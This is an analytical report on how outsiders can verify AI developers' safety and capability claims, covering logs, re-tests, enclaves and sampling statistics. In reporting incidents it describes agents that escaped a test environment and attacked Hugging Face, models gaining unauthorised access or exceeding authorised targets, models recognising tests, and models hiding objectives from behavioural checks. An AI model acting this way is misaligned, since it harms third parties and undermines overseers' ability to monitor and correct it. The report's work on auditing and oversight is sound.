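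Outsiders can improve a developer's figures just by asking for the underlying records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of unauthorised access during cybersecurity tests, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explained that this search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while preparing material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

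Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no further cases of similar or greater severity. The first count, a few weeks earlier, had missed one incident in four, apparently without intent to mislead. The result of the larger search again depends on Anthropic's own model and records.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

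In at least one prominent case, outside testing supported what the developer had said. OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, the level its framework reserves for extremely capable attackers. OpenAI defines two ways for a model to reach that level:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
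- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tested both models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network with help from the security company SpecterOps. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find.

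| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models. Twelve successes in twelve runs would be surprising if the true success rate on this network were below about 78%. But all twelve runs used the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how the model would do against other companies. The test had one advantage over most published benchmarks, which is that the models are very unlikely to have learned the solution in training, because the network was new and they broke in the first time the institute tried them on it.

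The set-up made the task easier than a real attack. No security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The AI Security Institute also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warned that the results did not reflect performance with those safeguards on. Switching them off was the right way to test a capability claim, since safeguards would hide part of the ability, but it leaves OpenAI's safety claims about the public product untested.

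Zero Energy is evidence about carrying out a whole attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports an outside test by the security company Irregular, bears more directly on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Success on challenges labelled Hard rose from 17% to 39%, but neither model solved any labelled Elite. This doesn't contradict the rating, because a model has to meet only one of OpenAI's two conditions, but it suggests that the case for the second condition is stronger. The labels may be a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model, because the older model did slightly better on the Hard challenges (17%) than on the Easy ones (14%).

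The UK result shows that a government body can independently check a claim about a dangerous ability for a few hundred dollars per attempt, once the test exists. It is weak evidence about how reliable developers' reassuring claims are, because OpenAI had said that its models were dangerous, and claims of danger are easier to confirm.

### Safety arguments that fell short

Since 2025 METR has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the first of these reports described the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as "very low but not negligible". The reports resemble the safety case that a nuclear plant files, and are about the closest AI developers come to publishing a full dossier.

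About sixty pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cover the danger that a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe. One of the argument's eight main claims is that hidden misalignment that is both severe and present throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, its experience with training designed to cause trouble, its knowledge of how it trained the current models, and tests of how they behave. It says that each of these, taken alone, shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

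Several moderately good reasons can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different causes. But test results from a model and its predecessors could all be unreliable for the same reason, if the models recognised that they were being tested. Anthropic lists this among the limitations and acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The chapter also includes a review by Claude, which is not an independent opinion on whether Claude can be trusted.

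Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the internal version of Anthropic's report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

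A method that would miss a high risk adds little reassurance when it finds a low one. Suppose that a developer's method gives the answer "low" 95% of the time when the risk really is low, and 60% of the time when it is high. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and then hears the answer "low", should still think there is a chance of about 6.6%. (These percentages are invented for illustration, and METR gave no such figures.)

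Because METR's agreement depends mainly on the model's limited abilities, a more capable model would need a new argument, even if the developer kept the same safeguards and training methods. The developer may not have long to write it, since GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy but its successor did so in every completed run.

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omissions therefore made a safeguard look better, whatever Anthropic's reason for them, and someone reading only the public version could not have known this. The examples did not reverse METR's view of the overall risk, which had not depended much on the monitoring.

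Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that it did neither, and that while Anthropic checked the text they changed wording and some details but none of their conclusions. The published criticism is sharp, which supports their account.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments about a different danger, that AI might automate research and speed it up to a catastrophic degree. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker model. METR later updated its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make, but still found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

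For the August report, METR had much more access, including extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible, because a warning threshold is supposed to be crossed while the risk is still low. The second is arguably more important for a registry, because a developer that doesn't notice its models have crossed the threshold may also be late with the precautions that should follow.

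The public cannot follow most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions about automated research. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this because the information could help rival developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed important evidence it could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

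METR agreed that the risk was low on both August topics. A registry that recorded only whether an outsider agreed with the developer would show two confirmed claims, but not the weak monitoring or the possibly missed warning. ECHA's compliance checks avoid this mistake, because a chemical dossier with inadequate evidence fails even if the chemical turns out to be harmless.

### California's case against OpenAI

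In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over what the company had told the public about its internal testing. The case follows the July attack on Hugging Face by experimental OpenAI agents that had left their test environment. The allegations are unproved, and the state makes them "on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a party believes but may not be able to prove from its own knowledge.

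The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public when it said that it tested experimental models in secure environments and monitored them closely. In the weeks before the attack, the state says, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The state also accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies and continuing tests despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

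These disputes concern safety claims, not capability claims, and nobody could settle them by testing a model that is on sale. An investigator would need the logs from the test environment, the monitoring system's alerts, and records of who read them and when.

The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. But the complaint also says OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

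That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counts as losing control. An agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that broke into a database might each count once. Comparing the 80 with Anthropic's four incidents would be a mistake for the same reason. A registry that required both companies to file incident counts would first have to define an incident.

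While Astra was still in development, OpenAI wrote that the model had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also said it had scaled up testing of its safeguards and security controls to suit a model that might reach the Critical level. Those steps concern a later model and do not answer the state's main charge that OpenAI's earlier assurances about containment and monitoring were misleading when OpenAI gave them.

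The complaint's title page cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53, which bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The court has not yet decided the case. The investigation began because another company noticed an attack, and no routine check of OpenAI's safety claims had found a problem before then.

### Who gets examined

Outsiders have studied only a small part of the industry in any depth. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, based on a pilot study with four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), examined the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. The UK's published results on Zero Energy cover three models, all from OpenAI, although the institute expects to test other companies' models. The transparency index and the framework scores each cover about a dozen companies, but are based only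 on the companies' documents.

Nobody has drawn a random sample of developers' claims and checked them. Outsiders test what a developer gives them access to, what they have the resources to repeat, or what an incident has made suspicious. ECHA chooses suspicious dossiers to check, which raises its failure rate. With AI the bias could go either way, because incidents draw attention to bad claims, while the companies that volunteer access are probably the more careful ones.

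Developers that disclose more also give outside reviewers more to criticise. Anthropic had the highest score for its framework, yet METR has criticised its safety arguments more often than any other company's in the published reviews described here, largely because Anthropic wrote long arguments and let METR read them. Counting each developer's documented faults would therefore penalise those that disclose the most.

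## How to test a claim in a registry entry

Suppose a dossier contains the sentence "The model cannot give expert-level help with virology experiments." An auditor can't test that claim yet, because it doesn't specify the version of the model, what counts as expert-level help, or how hard anyone tried to get such help. Once the developer supplies those details, the auditor can read the logs, put new questions to the model, and check that the company is serving the model it tested. Cryptographic methods can also prove that a test took place. All of these methods work better on claims that a model can do something than on claims that it can't.

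### What to file with a claim

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A reviewer gives the developer's report a full point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria.

A developer that followed STREAM would have to replace the virology sentence with a claim that an auditor could test, such as: "We gave version 3.1, with its public safeguards on, 200 multiple-choice questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. It answered 38% correctly. We had decided beforehand that a score below 60%, the average for science students, would rule out expert-level ability." (The numbers are invented, but the 60% threshold follows an example in STREAM.)

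STREAM covers most of what an auditor needs, but it is a standard for public reports, and a registry can ask developers for further information in confidence.

| Item | What STREAM requires | What an auditor also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, whether one is identical to the released model, and which safeguards were on | A fixed copy of the tested version |
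| Test set | Number and format of questions, how the answer key was made, one example | All the questions |
| Prompts and tools | A sufficiently detailed description of the elicitation | The exact text, code and settings |
| Elicitation effort | Covered by the same description | Computing time, staff hours, and approaches the team tried and dropped |
| Runs and uncertainty | Number of runs, a typical or maximum score, a measure of uncertainty | The result of every run |
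| Meaning of the score | Scores that would rule the ability in or out, and whether the developer chose them before the test | A dated copy of the plan, filed before the test |
| Raw logs | Not required | All of them |

The date of the plan matters because a developer that has already seen a score of 58% can set its threshold at 60%. The measure of uncertainty matters because the choice of questions alone gives a score of 38% on 200 questions a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

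If the answers are in prose, the dossier must also identify who or what marked them. Developers often use another AI model as the marker, and McCaslin and colleagues cite research showing that models recognise answers from their own family and mark them more generously. Changing the marker can therefore change the score even if the tested model stays the same.

STREAM scores only how a test is reported, so a developer could get full marks for a badly designed test by describing the design accurately. STREAM also does little about results that a developer leaves out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer reporting template, partly fills this gap. It requires developers to state whether they ran the test on earlier versions of the model without reporting it, and whether the published results come from a version other than the released one.

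Companies may object that a full filing would expose dangerous details. STREAM lets them withhold these details from the public if they show the details to an independent body, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already share many details of their tests with national AI safety institutes and similar organisations, so the main change would be to make this compulsory.

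### The same model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one set-up and 70.3% with another.

The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember between moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, describes them for the slightly older GPT-6 Astra. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores and the cost of each run at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

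| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

If a registry recorded only "GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, 99.9%", an auditor who repeated the test with the standard set-up and medium effort would get 38.6%, and might wrongly accuse OpenAI of inventing its result. If the entry were "38.6%", a re-test with the same settings would confirm it, but it would understate the results available to a customer with the adapter, who could get almost every puzzle right.

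The set-up can change which model looks better. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% with the standard set-up. ARC Prize's main results table has GPT-6.2 ahead by 100% to 97.72%, presumably because the table uses adapter scores.

Journalists also compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW pointed out that the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard set-up, and admitted that it had made the same comparison. With the standard set-up for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large increase.

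OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about which kind of score is fairer. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the surrounding software as well as the model, while ARC Prize said it used a standard set-up without companies' own settings to compare models fairly. A registry needs scores from a standard set-up to compare developers, and the best score a realistic user could get to judge a dangerous ability. For GPT-6 Astra on these puzzles, that best score was about 37 points higher than the score from the standard set-up.

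### Reading the logs

The easiest check is to read the developer's logs, because it doesn't require running the model again. A useful log contains the full prompt, the settings, the model's reply, everything it did with its tools, any error messages, the score and the time.

In the virology example, suppose the logs show that the model refused 90 of the 200 questions, and that the developer counted every refusal as a wrong answer. The model answered the other 110 and got 76 right. The filed score of 38% is accurate, but the model was right on 69% of the questions it attempted, which is above the 60% threshold. The refused questions may have been harder, so the 69% is only a rough guide to how the model would score without refusals. Even so, the developer can't use the 38% to rule out a score above the threshold, because someone who got around the safeguards might get the other answers too.

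A low score may reflect what the model can't do, what the testers failed to draw out, or what the safeguards blocked. McCaslin and colleagues describe this ambiguity as a common weakness of published results. To separate these causes, an auditor can sort the failures into wrong answers, refusals, crashed tools and attempts that ran out of time. Only the wrong answers are evidence of inability. If 200 attempts at a task produce 120 refusals, 80 wrong answers and no successes, only the 80 wrong answers count. At 95% confidence, they are compatible with a true success rate of up to 3.7%, compared with 1.5% if all 200 attempts had been wrong answers.

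Logs can show whether the developer followed the method it described, but not what the developer left out of the logs. A team could try ten prompts informally and log only the last one. It could also omit records by accident, as Anthropic did when its first search for security incidents overlooked a set of transcripts.

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different string, which makes later tampering easier to detect. If the developer sends the registry a hash of its logs on the day of the test, the developer can keep the logs private and still prove months later that it has not edited them. *Evaluation Cards* lists cryptographic commitments of this kind as one way to support a result whose details have to stay secret. A hash can't show that the logs were false from the start, or that other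 runs took place. To check for these problems, an auditor could compare the logs with the bills for computing time, which would include charges for unreported runs.

### Asking new questions

If a model's training data included the test questions, repeating the test will only reproduce the inflated score. An auditor can avoid this by using questions that the developer has never seen.

According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize reports top scores only on puzzles that it keeps wholly or partly private. It also checks that the puzzles are fair. For ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of its test, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept only those that at least two people had solved. An auditor who writes new virology questions needs virologists to check them in a similar way, because bad questions could also cause a low score.

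New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones. The auditor can check this by testing a second model, from another company, on both sets. Suppose the developer's model scores 80% on the old questions and 60% on the new ones. If the second model's score falls from 75% to 57%, the new questions are probably harder. If its score stays at 75%, the developer's model had probably learned the old questions.

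A small set of new questions often won't show whether a developer's reported result is accurate. If a developer reports 10% on 200 questions and the auditor gets 17% on 200 new ones, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time. With 50 questions in each set, it would do so about 30% of the time.

Most leading models run on their developers' computers, so the developers receive every question used in a test. An auditor should assume that those questions are no longer secret. Experts then have to write a new set for the next test, which makes re-testing more expensive. Running the model can also be expensive. ARC Prize's bills for a single set of puzzles ranged from $17,000 to $48,000.

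The auditor should run the model twice. The first run copies the developer's prompts, tools and settings to check whether the reported score was right. The second uses whatever prompts and tools seem most likely to succeed, with the safeguards off, to check whether the developer's conclusion still holds. In the virology example, the first run might give 36%, close enough to the reported 38% to show that the developer reported its test honestly, and the second might give 71%, which would show that its conclusion about the model was wrong.

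### Checking that customers get the tested model

A sound result is of little use if the company tested one model and released another. STREAM requires developers to state whether the tested and released models are identical, and an auditor can check their answer in two ways.

An auditor can check whether the public service runs the tested model by comparing their outputs. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently, and the auditor has to compare how often each answer appears. Suppose the tested copy answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and the public service 60% of the time. With about 350 answers from each, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The test costs little and doesn't require access to the model's parameters, but the auditor needs a preserved copy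 of the tested model or a large stock of its answers.

If the answers differ, the comparison does not show whether the cause is a new safety filter, a compressed copy that is cheaper to run, extra training, or something else. Matching answers are also limited evidence, because they cover only the questions the auditor asked. Retraining a model on chemistry might leave its answers about history unchanged, so the auditor should include questions closely related to the claim. The comparison also fails if the company recognises the auditor and sends them the approved version, much as software in Volkswagen's cars detected when they were on test rollers. Auditors can reduce that risk by using ordinary customer accounts.

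The other way is to compare cryptographic fingerprints, which are hashes of the file that holds the model's parameters. If the fingerprint of the model on the company's servers matches the one in the registry, the parameters are identical. But somebody trustworthy has to calculate the fingerprint on the servers that answer customers, because otherwise the company could just send in the old one. Even a trivial update to the parameters changes the whole fingerprint. New tools don't change it, although they may greatly increase what the model can do, so the registry should also record fingerprints of the instructions, filters and tools.

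Even a perfect match lasts only until the next update. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. The virology verdict might lapse if the company retrained the model, connected it to new laboratory software or weakened its safeguards.

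### Proving that a test took place

A developer may not want to share its model with an auditor, and the auditor may not want to share its test questions with the developer. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that lets them run a test without sharing either. The prototype uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a sealed area of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into.

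1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the questions and on the code that will run the test.
2. The enclave starts up and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement of which software is running, and the auditor and the developer each check the signature.
3. The auditor uploads the encrypted test, and the developer uploads the encrypted model.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result, with a signed statement that ties it to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
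5. The signed statement goes into a public log.

The developer can later run its public service in an enclave too. Each reply then comes with a signed statement that the audited model produced it, which also shows that customers are getting the tested version.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a small, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which they had to compress to fit. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests.

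| | Enclave | Ordinary graphics chip |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much. (The extra cost of 21.7 times in the paper's summary compares an ordinary processor without an enclave to a graphics chip.) A test that used a million tokens would still cost only $58. Time is a bigger problem, since one enclave would need more than six days for a job that takes the graphics chip under an hour and a half.

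Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on newer graphics chips would cost only about five times as much as normal use. At the time, those enclaves could not spread a model over several chips, as the largest models require. Compressing the model can get round this limit, but it lowers scores. Compression probably accounts for much of the prototype's gap between 51.4% and 58.9%, which is too large for an auditor to ignore when trying to rule out a dangerous ability.

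Everyone involved also has to trust the company that makes the secure hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. Researchers have broken into several kinds of enclave.

Zero-knowledge proofs could tie an answer to a model's fingerprint without requiring trust in a hardware maker, but Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower.

Both methods prove only that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. The prototype releases a single overall result, so the virology score of 38% would be correctly signed, but nobody would see the 90 refusals. To show refusals and crashes, the auditor would have to write test code that also counted them.

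*Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed three vendors' evaluation tools, including Google's, and found that none of them cryptographically signs its results. It concluded that companies could already produce ordinary test reports, but that results outsiders could verify cryptographically still needed research.

### Why "cannot" is harder to verify than "can"

A single success proves that a model can do something, whereas a low score may reflect either real inability or weak elicitation.

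GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official set-up, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing long histories tripled the score. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's settings. ARC Prize had measured the 7.8% correctly, but the score greatly understated the model's ability.

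OpenAI investigated the score because it seemed too low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. A developer has no such reason to question a low score on a bioweapons test, because the low score is good news. So auditors should be most suspicious of poor elicitation on tests like this, where the developer is least likely to notice it.

One way to look for a ceiling is to increase the reasoning effort and see whether the score keeps rising. GPT-6 Astra's score with the standard set-up rose at every step, from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum, so there was no sign of a ceiling. But a score that levels off can mislead too, because a different kind of change might still raise it. An auditor who adjusted only the reasoning effort might have concluded that the model's limit was somewhere above 60%, but TNW reported that with the adapter the model scored 96.7% even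 with its reasoning effort set to none.

Auditors can also check how well a testing team finds hidden skills. Someone trains a copy of the model to show a dangerous or unusual skill only in certain circumstances, then asks the team to find it. GAO tested Energy Star in a similar way, using fake products. If the team misses the planted skill, its failure to find one in the real model is weak evidence that none exists.

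Easier tests can also help. McCaslin and colleagues reason that a model that does badly on an easy test of some ability is probably weak at the harder real-world task. Multiple-choice questions about failed experiments are easier than guiding a beginner through a real one, so a score below the students' 60% would be fairly strong evidence against expert-level ability. A score above 60% would show much less and call for more tests. This reasoning holds only if the elicitation was good, because a model that refuses half the questions will fail even an easy test, whatever its ability.

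A registry may do better to ask for a narrower claim. An auditor can check whether "five virologists with 300 hours and $50,000 of computing time could not raise the model's score above 45%", but "the model cannot help with virology" is impossible to prove. A regulator can also see from the narrower claim what kind of attacker the evidence covers, which in this case does not include a hostile government that could easily spend more.

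### What a clean result rules out

Safety claims often depend on something not happening in a test. After an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%.

That is a big improvement, but how high the true failure rate could still be depends on the number of trials. If a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, its chance of passing all *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence. For large *n*, this rate is very close to 3/*n*.

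| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

After a thousand trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. That would be excellent for a chatbot's spelling mistakes, but it could be intolerable for an agent that might break into another company's computers. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

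The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and both assumptions usually make the result look better than it is. A developer might run 50 prompts 20 times each and report 1,000 trials. If the model reacts to a given prompt the same way every time, there are only 50 independent trials, and the limit is 5.8%. People who want to misuse a model also look for prompts that work, and they can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, someone who makes a thousand attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

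### Claims that behaviour may never settle

Some claims may be impossible to verify through testing, however many trials a developer runs. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this is true of claims about hidden objectives, which are goals a model pursues without revealing them. Laws and policies increasingly call for evidence that a model has none. Almost all the available evidence comes from watching what models do in tests, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. A model that hides its objective in every test leaves the same record as a model that has no such objective, so no amount of this evidence can tell them apart.

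Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for showing that a model has an ability, or for measuring bias and some kinds of robustness. They object to using them to prove the absence of hidden objectives or deception, to rule out early signs of a loss of control, or to put an upper bound on catastrophic abilities. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim, so a fragile claim may still be true.

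Testing can't expose a model that hides its objective perfectly, but it does help with one that sometimes slips. If a model revealed its objective in 1% of tests, its chance of passing a thousand independent tests would be about 1 in 23,000. Clean results are therefore good evidence against clumsy concealment but poor evidence against skilled concealment, and more capable models are likely to be more skilled at it.

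Seth and Sankarapu answer several objections, including that aviation and medical regulators also work with probabilities and do not demand proof. They reply that engineers understand the failures of aircraft and medical devices much better than those of AI models, and that physics and chemistry limit what aircraft and medical devices can do. The distinction is fair, but it supports requiring stronger evidence and does not show that probabilities are useless.

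Another objection is that a developer can make a model safe to use without knowing its objectives, by restricting what it can do. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such controls are valuable, but point out that controls don't show what the model's objectives are and protect people only while they work. The objection is stronger than Seth and Sankarapu allow, because a registry mainly needs to establish whether the model will cause serious harm, and METR could agree that Anthropic's models posed a low risk without any proof about their objectives. But METR relied mostly on the models' limited abilities, which is another claim about what a model cannot do.

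Seth and Sankarapu want developers to add evidence from inside the model. They propose three kinds:

- **Linear probes** are simple statistical tools that learn to recognise, from a model's internal signals, when it is doing something such as deceiving.
- **Activation patching** changes some of those signals during a run to find out which parts of the model cause a behaviour.
- **Before-and-after comparisons** show whether a safety feature appeared during safety training or was there already.

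Probes had promising results in a study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, catching 95 to 99% of deceptive answers in realistic scenarios and wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But even a 1% error rate produces many false alarms when deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 answers are deceptive, the probe would flag about 95 to 99 of them and about 1,000 honest answers, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Because probes learn from known examples of deception, they may also miss new kinds.

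Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is that evidence from inside a model could be as fragile as evidence from its behaviour while looking more scientific. To address this, they would require all three kinds of evidence to agree, and have an independent verifier reproduce each kind in an enclave against minimum standards fixed in advance. They think probes and small-scale patching are already feasible for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full procedure is not yet feasible for models above about 400 billion. If the pilot fails, they think governments should stop asking developers for claims that nobody can verify.

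A registry's form could now ask developers what they did to look for hidden objectives, how often those methods find one that somebody has deliberately planted, and what would limit the damage if those methods missed one. Requiring developers to state that their model "has no hidden objectives" would give the registry no useful information, because every developer would sign.

### Writing the verdict

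Seth and Sankarapu propose that the verifier publish a report whatever the outcome, with one of three verdicts: reproduced, partly reproduced or not reproduced. A registry also needs a separate verdict on whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and a way to record that a claim was too vague to test, so that vagueness does not count in the developer's favour.

For the virology claim, the auditor might write: "We reproduced the score (36%, against 38% reported). The results do not support the conclusion, because the model scored 71% on new questions with its safeguards off. These findings apply to version 3.1 with the tools listed, and lapse if either changes." The developer could then withdraw the claim, or claim instead that its safeguards prevent the model from giving this help. The auditor would have to start a new test for that claim and try to get past the safeguards.

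## How many claims to check, and which

Re-testing one virology claim can require new questions, several virologists and two runs of the model. A dossier might contain 200 claims, so most registries will have to choose which ones to check that thoroughly. A fairly small random sample will usually catch a developer that has filed many false claims, but will probably miss a single false one. If the conclusion about safety depends on one claim, the auditor should check that claim whether or not it is in the sample.

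### The chance of finding a false claim

Suppose that D of the N claims in a dossier are false, and an auditor picks n claims at random to check. For now, assume that a check always exposes a false claim. The auditor then finds nothing only if all n claims come from the N − D true ones. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n claims from N, and C(N − D, n) of them include no false claim. The detection probability, meaning the chance of finding at least one false claim, is therefore:

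1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

Suppose a dossier contains 200 claims, 10 of them false, and an auditor checks 20 picked at random. The first claim is true with probability 190/200. If it is, the next is true with probability 189/199, and so on down to 171/181. Multiplying these 20 fractions gives a 34% chance that all 20 claims are true, so the auditor has a 66% chance of finding at least one false claim. Raising that to 95% takes 51 checks.

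| False claims among 200 | Chance of finding at least one with 20 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 190 |
| 2 | 19% | 155 |
| 5 | 41% | 90 |
| 10 | 66% | 51 |
| 20 | 89% | 27 |

The right target depends on how much harm a miss could do. According to the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO), inspectors commonly aim for 99% with imported plants for planting, but 80 to 95% with imported fruit, vegetables and cut flowers.

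### Checks that miss, and checks that accuse the innocent

Real checks sometimes pass a false claim. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a study of how to find nuclear warheads hidden among satellites, gives an approximation for this case. If the inspector examines a small fraction f of the items, and each check detects a bad item with probability κ, the chance of finding none of the D bad items is about (1 − κf)^D.

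If an auditor detects 70% of the false claims they check, checking 20 of the dossier's 200 claims gives them a 52% chance of finding at least one false claim, down from 66%. They would need to check about 73 claims, up from 51, to raise that chance to 95%.

Even that is optimistic for AI, because the formula assumes that checks fail independently. An auditor who is bad at elicitation may miss every understated ability in the dossier for the same reason. If there is a 30% chance that the auditor's methods can't expose any of the ten false claims, checking all 200 claims still gives only a 70% chance of finding a false one. A second team with different methods might raise that chance.

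A re-test also needs a sample of its own, because the auditor can ask the model only so many questions. Say a developer claims that its model handles 85% of risky requests safely, and the true figure is 80%. The auditor wants to flag an honest 85% no more than 5% of the time, and to catch a true 80% in 90% of re-tests. The number of questions this takes is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 1.282 × √(0.80 × 0.20)) / (0.85 − 0.80)]² ≈ 484

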